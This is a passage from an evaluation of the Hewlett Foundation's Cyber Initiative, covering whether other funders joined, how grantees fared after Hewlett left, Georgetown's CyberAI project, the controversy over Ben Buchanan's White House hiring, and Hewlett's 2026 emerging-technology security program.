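Hewlett could more plausibly have affected the quality of coverage than the amount. Aday recommended conferences and workshops to introduce reporters to more experts, and Hewlett ran one, a media roundtable called Verify. The fifth, in spring 2024, brought together 90 journalists, officials, researchers and executives, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Navigating the future* (2024). But the George Washington series tracked news coverage as a whole and had no comparison group, so it could not isolate the effect of Hewlett's grants. Comparing stories from before and after such events, by reporters who attended and colleagues who did not, would have come closer to measuring that effect.

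### Did other funders follow?

Hewlett had hoped since 2014 that others would help pay for the field. Among the early partners, Felicis Ventures supported the Stanford observatory, and Microsoft and Mastercard joined Hewlett in backing the CyberPeace Institute, which opened in Geneva in 2019 to help victims of cyberattacks. But when Hewlett renewed the program, Inside Philanthropy still called Hewlett "the one big foundation" working on cybersecurity threats.

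Around 2021, Hewlett, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Gula Tech Foundation organized an open letter asking other donors to join them in funding cybersecurity. Newmark founded the classified advertising site Craigslist, and Ron and Cyndi Gula made their money in cybersecurity. As the R Street Institute's *A push for cybersecurity philanthropic giving launches* pointed out, some of the 30 signers would benefit directly from more giving. R Street was one of them. Hewlett still needed such a letter seven years into its program, which suggests that its example had not persuaded many foundations.

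The letter's organizers used the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, to show how little money cyber received. Since 2012 it had received less than 1% of the $3.7 billion that foundations gave to peace and security, compared with 7% for nuclear issues. That share would be less than $37 million, but Hewlett's three anchor grants alone came to $45 million, so the count must be incomplete. The index probably classed much of Hewlett's giving as education or technology. The data support the view that security funders neglected cyber, but they can't show how much money the field had or whether Hewlett was attracting more.

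More money arrived later. By 2023, Google, Newmark, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute were supporting Berkeley's center, and four companies, including Meta and the security firm Fortinet, were partners in its 2030 scenarios. In 2024 Newmark pledged $100 million to cybersecurity, about three-fifths of what Hewlett had spent in ten years.

Google's gift is the best evidence that Hewlett's funding attracted other donors, since it went to a network that a Hewlett-founded center had helped create. Newmark's pledge is harder to connect to Hewlett. Both donors favored practical protection and training over the long-term policy research that Hewlett had found missing in 2014. Google also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate technology, so its money doesn't fully replace money from a foundation with no such interest.

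Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought other funders would have been more likely to join if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on, and that its large first grants may have made their help seem unnecessary. In response, the evaluators suggested exploring more collaborative funding. But they also thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will risk money on work with uncertain results that are hard to measure.

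The evaluators' defense of Hewlett going first is stronger for 2014 than for the 2017 renewal. In 2014, there was almost no other philanthropic money to crowd out, and Hewlett's tax deadline left little time to find partners for the anchor grants. By 2017, Hewlett had three years of experience to show other foundations and could have offered to match their grants. Nobody has named a foundation that stayed away because of Hewlett, but a grants database wouldn't show that a funder had decided it wasn't needed.

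### Money after Hewlett left

In its closing statement, the Hewlett Foundation predicted that the field would "persist and thrive" without it. Informing Change, the foundation's evaluator, expected the university programs to continue but thought it unclear whether the think tanks and other nonprofits had enough money to last.

Universities have tuition, endowments and permanent faculty, and Hewlett gave some of them extra help as it wound down its funding. In 2023 it added to the reserves of Berkeley's center. The grant record *Florida International University* shows that Hewlett also paid for that university to hire consultants and plan how to sustain its cyber policy program. The Stanford observatory's troubles show that belonging to a rich university doesn't guarantee a center's budget.

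The anchor think tanks face different risks. The Carnegie Endowment and R Street work on many other subjects, so either could let its cyber work shrink and still survive comfortably. The CyberPeace Institute works only on cyber issues, but its work with victims may appeal to the donors who now pay for clinics and practical protection. Policy research has fewer obvious funders. Before the exit, Hewlett's staff had offered grantees fundraising help and consultants, although the evaluators thought more grantees would have used the consultants if Hewlett had explained more clearly what each could do.

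## How the initiative reached AI policy and became a model for a new program

The Cyber Initiative's money most clearly reached AI policy through Hewlett's fourth anchor think tank, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET opened in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect national security. That November, CSET (2019) announced a $2 million Hewlett grant for CyberAI, its project on cybersecurity and AI.

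### CyberAI at Georgetown

Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown, was the project's first lead. He planned to study the speed of automated hacking, its power to attack, its usefulness for defense and the risk of accidents. For example, an automated attack might do more damage than intended and lead to an escalation that neither country wanted. The team would also study the security of AI systems themselves, which attackers can fool with misleading data. Hewlett funded this work three years before ChatGPT was released.

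Hewlett later added $3 million, which brought its support to $5 million over five years, as CSET reported. By then John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was running the project.

One of the best examples of its early work is a May 2021 report on GPT-3, OpenAI's text-writing model. Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova examined how propagandists might use it. According to CSET, they concluded that such a model could greatly reduce the work of writing disinformation and help it reach more people, and might also make it more effective. Members of the team also advised Congress. CSET records that Lohn testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI in cyber operations and to two House subcommittees about the security of open-source software. The testimony shows that Congress wanted to hear from the team, but it doesn't show whether the team's advice changed any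 votes.

The project has continued beyond Hewlett's five-year grant. It began with questions about automated hacking and now also studies the financing, chips and algorithms behind AI. CSET's 2025 annual report (CSET, 2026) describes CyberAI's work on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and on the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI. A September 2026 report listed on the project's page (CSET, *CyberAI*) examines whether regulators could catch smugglers by checking the location of AI chips.

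### Where the people went

Buchanan left for the White House in 2021, little more than a year after CyberAI started work. He served there until 2025 as special adviser on AI and helped coordinate the Biden administration's main AI efforts, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *A Conversation with Ben Buchanan on National Security and AI Policy*. He is now a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

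Lohn followed a path closer to the one that former officials had recommended to Camber Collective in 2016. He joined the National Security Council staff in 2023 under a personnel agreement with CSET, then returned to the center, where he could apply what he had learned about how government uses research. By April 2026 he was leading CyberAI, according to *Drew Lohn Bio* (2026) from USCC, the congressional commission on US-China economic and security relations.

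Buchanan's move also drew criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had hired him into the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later supported the limits on chip exports to China that Buchanan had helped design. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz argued that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from inside the government.

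Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He noted that the Trump administration had used the same hiring law. The Examiner acknowledged that ties to a think tank don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's views. Its documents show how Buchanan was hired and paid but contain no evidence that a funder told him what to do.

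These events also make it harder to credit Hewlett with Buchanan's government career. Hewlett funded Buchanan's project, but the man who brought him into the White House had been his boss at a center that another foundation created.

### Five million dollars out of a hundred

Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET was $55 million over five years, according to *Georgetown University*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET says an enlarged agreement added $42 million and brought the center's total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Open Philanthropy had thus committed $97 million, about nineteen times what Hewlett gave CyberAI.

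Much of the larger sum was also flexible, because the $38.9 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in August 2021 was for general support. CSET could probably have afforded a cybersecurity team without Hewlett, although it might have started later or hired fewer people. Open Philanthropy (2021) also paid for a separate Georgetown fellowship on AI and cybersecurity policy, so Hewlett wasn't the only foundation interested in combining the two subjects.

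Hewlett has a strong claim to credit for CyberAI as a distinct project, which CSET says it created with Hewlett's money. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation later followed Hewlett by giving the project $250,000, partly to study cybersecurity and AI education in high schools. CSET's director welcomed this as a sign that "another funder has seen the importance" of the work, though the amount was only a twentieth of Hewlett's. Hewlett has a much weaker claim to credit for CSET's wider influence, including through the many other staff who entered government.

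Hewlett's support for CSET also continued after the Cyber Initiative ended. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Georgetown University* (2024), shows $275,000 in general support for one year, awarded ten months after the initiative closed. CSET's annual report lists Hewlett again among its 2025 donors, in the $100,000 to $999,999 range. Open Philanthropy does not appear on that list under either name. The only donors above $1 million were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google's charitable arm. Open Philanthropy's absence doesn't prove that it has stopped funding CSET, because a list of one year's gifts may leave out money promised earlier. But it gives some support to the 2023 evaluators' doubts about whether the think tanks had secure funding.

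### AI work inside other grantees

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity started its AI Security Initiative about five years before its 2023 annual report, well before most policymakers were paying attention to AI. Its researchers wrote a guide to what makes an AI system trustworthy, to accompany the voluntary risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST included the guide in its online resource center. Another team, led by Anthony Barrett, wrote risk-management practices for large language models and other general-purpose systems. The center also helps run the AI Policy Hub, which trains graduate students to develop AI policy. The hub's second group of six fellows worked on projects that included preventing language models from deceiving people.

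There is no evidence that Hewlett paid for this AI work. In its annual report, the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity credits Hewlett only with the founding gift and the addition to its reserves, and doesn't say who paid for the AI programs. Hewlett's contribution was therefore probably indirect. It helped pay for an institution whose staff could take up a new subject when they saw that it mattered, which is the purpose of anchor grants.

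Florida A&M University is a more direct case. The Hewlett Foundation paid for its Cyber Policy Institute, but the university itself broadened the subject to include AI. The change made sense for students entering a job market where AI is widespread, though it left less room for the cyber policy teaching that Hewlett had set out to support.

### A new program in 2026

The Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a successor of sorts, the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, at the Aspen Security Forum on July 16, 2026. It aims to spend $100 million through 2031 on security problems arising from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Eli Sugarman, who directed the Cyber Initiative, is leading it while it gets started.

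The program has three priorities. It will help defend power grids, hospitals and other essential systems against attackers who use AI. It will try to reduce the dangers of new technologies, beginning with biotechnology and quantum computing, while there is still time to build in safeguards. It will also help American states, allied governments and others write rules for these technologies.

Hewlett's president, the physicist Amber Miller, argued for such a program in RealClearPolicy's *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight*. She wrote that government moves too slowly and industry too fast for either to manage AI's risks alone, and that independent institutions can help because their expertise is "not beholden to either government or industry." She was especially worried about hospitals, power grids and traffic systems, which have many owners and are poorly protected. She also warned that AI was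 advancing biological discovery faster than safety systems could adapt.

This is close to the case Garcia and colleagues made for nonprofits in 2014. It is a good argument for having independent experts, but it doesn't show that officials will listen to them, and many of Camber's interviewees had doubted that they would. The dispute over CSET also shows that an institution can be independent of government and still face suspicion because of its donors.

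Hewlett had begun making exploratory grants before the announcement. It announced $10 million of them in February 2026 and planned another $10 million by the end of the year. One of the first grants was $2.5 million over two years for Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security. The institute plans to build a test system that generates imitation propaganda with AI, hides it among real online conversations and tries to detect it (Vanderbilt University, 2026). CyberAI examined the same problem in its GPT-3 report five years earlier, but the Vanderbilt project aims to produce a tool that other researchers can use.

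The Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank at Stanford, also received $2.5 million. Its new Tech Futures Lab will run scenarios and war games with officials, investors and company leaders to anticipate technological surprises. The political scientist Amy Zegart leads it with Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy.

A later grant of $3.4 million pays for an experiment at the University of Virginia. AI companies and governments judge biological risk largely from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model knows. The researchers want to find out how well benchmark scores predict what a person can do with the model's help. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026), they will recruit about 150 biology students and randomly assign each to use either a leading AI model or a web search to write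 or correct laboratory instructions. A partner company will then try to carry out the instructions, using harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them. Random assignment will let the researchers separate the effect of AI from differences between the students, a kind of comparison Hewlett never had for the Cyber Initiative.

### What Hewlett kept and what it changed

The new program's budget of about $20 million a year is probably close to what the Cyber Initiative spent, after adjusting for inflation. The Cyber Initiative spent an average of nearly $17 million a year because it grew well beyond the annual budget Hewlett planned in 2014, which was a fifth of the new program's.

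Hewlett's initial grants to its main recipients, Vanderbilt and Hoover, were each a sixth of what MIT, Stanford and Berkeley each received in 2014. Universities are still prominent, but many of the people involved have worked in government. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, directs Hoover, and the retired general Paul Nakasone directs the Vanderbilt institute. Their government experience should help with the old complaint that academics didn't understand how government works. Hoover may also reach conservatives who distrusted the earlier network. But well-known former officials may again dominate the advice policymakers hear, which was another complaint in 2016.

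Hewlett seems aware of that risk. In its advertisement for a permanent director, *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative* (2026), it asks for someone who can identify "up-and-coming stars who are not yet getting enough airtime." The director will also map the field's experts and gaps. If Hewlett does this early and keeps the results, it will have the baseline it lacked in 2014.

The foundation still presents itself as practical and nonpartisan, but the new program is less neutral than the old one. In announcing it, the foundation supported "vital American leadership" in governing technology. It also pays to help states write AI rules, which is controversial. In 2025 Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, and three CSET researchers argued publicly against the idea. The foundation has taken a side in that dispute by funding this work, even if it has no view on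 what the rules should say.

The first grants vary in how much freedom they give. Vanderbilt can use part of its money for new national security problems as they arise, which fits the 2023 finding that grantees valued flexible support. Hoover's grant is for a particular lab and an annual meeting, and Virginia's is for a particular study. These narrower grants aren't necessarily a step backward, since a defined experiment needs its own budget. But Hewlett hasn't yet shown whether it will offer the long, flexible grants that it gave think tanks after 2017.

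It has also continued to fund work abroad, although the Cyber Initiative was at first limited to American institutions. Virtual Routes' *The Emerging Technology and Security Observatory* (2026) announces $1.25 million over three years for the organization, which runs cybersecurity fellowships and courses in Europe.

Hewlett appears to be following the evaluators' suggestion to involve other funders sooner. The new director is supposed to find projects to fund jointly with foundations, companies, governments and individuals. The foundation also wants to work with technology companies while keeping its independence. These are still intentions, and Hewlett also hoped for other funders in 2014. The announcement of the new program doesn't name any foundation that has agreed to share the cost.

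The new program is scheduled to end in 2031 but has no published plan for what grantees will do afterward. The date may change, since the Cyber Initiative also began as a five-year program and lasted almost ten. Grantees would benefit from knowing early whether to expect a renewal, because a center that hires staff expecting one will have little time to find other money if it doesn't come.

### Have other funders copied it?

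Hewlett has used the Cyber Initiative as a model for its new program. Hewlett said in its announcement that the program builds on the initiative, and it put the initiative's old director in charge. No AI governance or safety funder outside Hewlett appears to have said publicly that it modeled a program on the initiative.

Like Hewlett, Open Philanthropy paid for a think tank, hired experts through it and supported fellowships, but these similarities aren't enough to show that it borrowed Hewlett's methods. It launched CSET ten months before Hewlett joined. Hewlett didn't invent the approach either. In 2014, Inside Philanthropy compared the initiative to the 1980s, when foundations paid academics and policy specialists to work on nuclear security. Funders who want to build AI expertise could have learned from that example or reached the same idea on their own.

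Informing Change wrote its 2023 summary partly for other funders, telling them that they didn't need deep technical expertise to support cyber policy. This shows that Hewlett wanted others to learn from its experience, but no AI funder has said publicly that it used the advice.

Humanity AI takes a different approach to funding work on AI. It is a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Its ten founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations, but not Hewlett. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, sponsors the project.

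The coalition also chooses some grantees differently from Hewlett, whose programs have mostly supported experts who advise people in power. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited American nonprofits to compete for $10 million and encouraged applications from groups that had never seen themselves as having a role in AI. It wants workers, artists, students and teachers to decide how AI affects them, and will support efforts to challenge uses of AI that harm their communities.

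Losing one of ten partners should do less damage than losing a field's only large funder. Shared funding also makes it less likely that one foundation's large early grants will crowd out others. But ten foundations have to agree on priorities, and all of them could lose interest at about the same time. It is too early to know whether Humanity AI's grantees will be any more secure.

### Why the model may not work for AI

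In 2014 Hewlett could become the most important foundation in cyber policy because hardly anyone else was funding it. That isn't possible in AI. Humanity AI plans to spend five times as much as Hewlett over a similar period, and Open Philanthropy committed nearly as much to CSET alone as Hewlett now plans to spend on three technologies. There is also less need to build a field from scratch, since CSET already has teams working on AI governance, biotechnology, the workforce and military uses. Hewlett's money will probably matter more if it funds specific work that others have neglected, such as the Virginia experiment.

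AI also changes faster than universities usually work. Berkeley's clinic and Florida A&M's degree both took years to develop. In less than five years, CyberAI went from studying propaganda written by GPT-3 to explaining a hacking campaign run largely by AI. The Virginia study could produce results about a model that people no longer use, but other researchers could repeat the experiment with newer models.

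AI companies are another difficulty. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, described them as working with "very few meaningful limits from governments of any kind." In September 2026 the leaders of three of the largest said they favored slowing the development of the most advanced systems. In *Holding up more voices in this big week* (2026), Palfrey welcomed their statements but doubted they would change anything. If companies can ignore their own leaders' warnings, a think tank's report may have little effect unless a government is willing to act on it.

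Companies also know more about the technology than most outsiders do. In a discussion reported in *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026), Zegart described expertise moving from governments to private companies and explained why the most advanced models need independent testing. An outside expert can study a published encryption standard without permission, but testing an unreleased AI model requires the company's cooperation, which Hewlett can't guarantee even if it pays for the expert's time.

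Corporate money was already common in cyber policy when Hewlett arrived. In AI policy, even organizations with large philanthropic grants receive it. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI among its donors, but CSET also requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest and says it controls its own research agenda. Money from a foundation with no stake in AI companies could be especially valuable to such a center because it would make the center less dependent on companies whose products it studies. But the grants would have to be large and flexible enough to let the center turn down corporate money when necessary.
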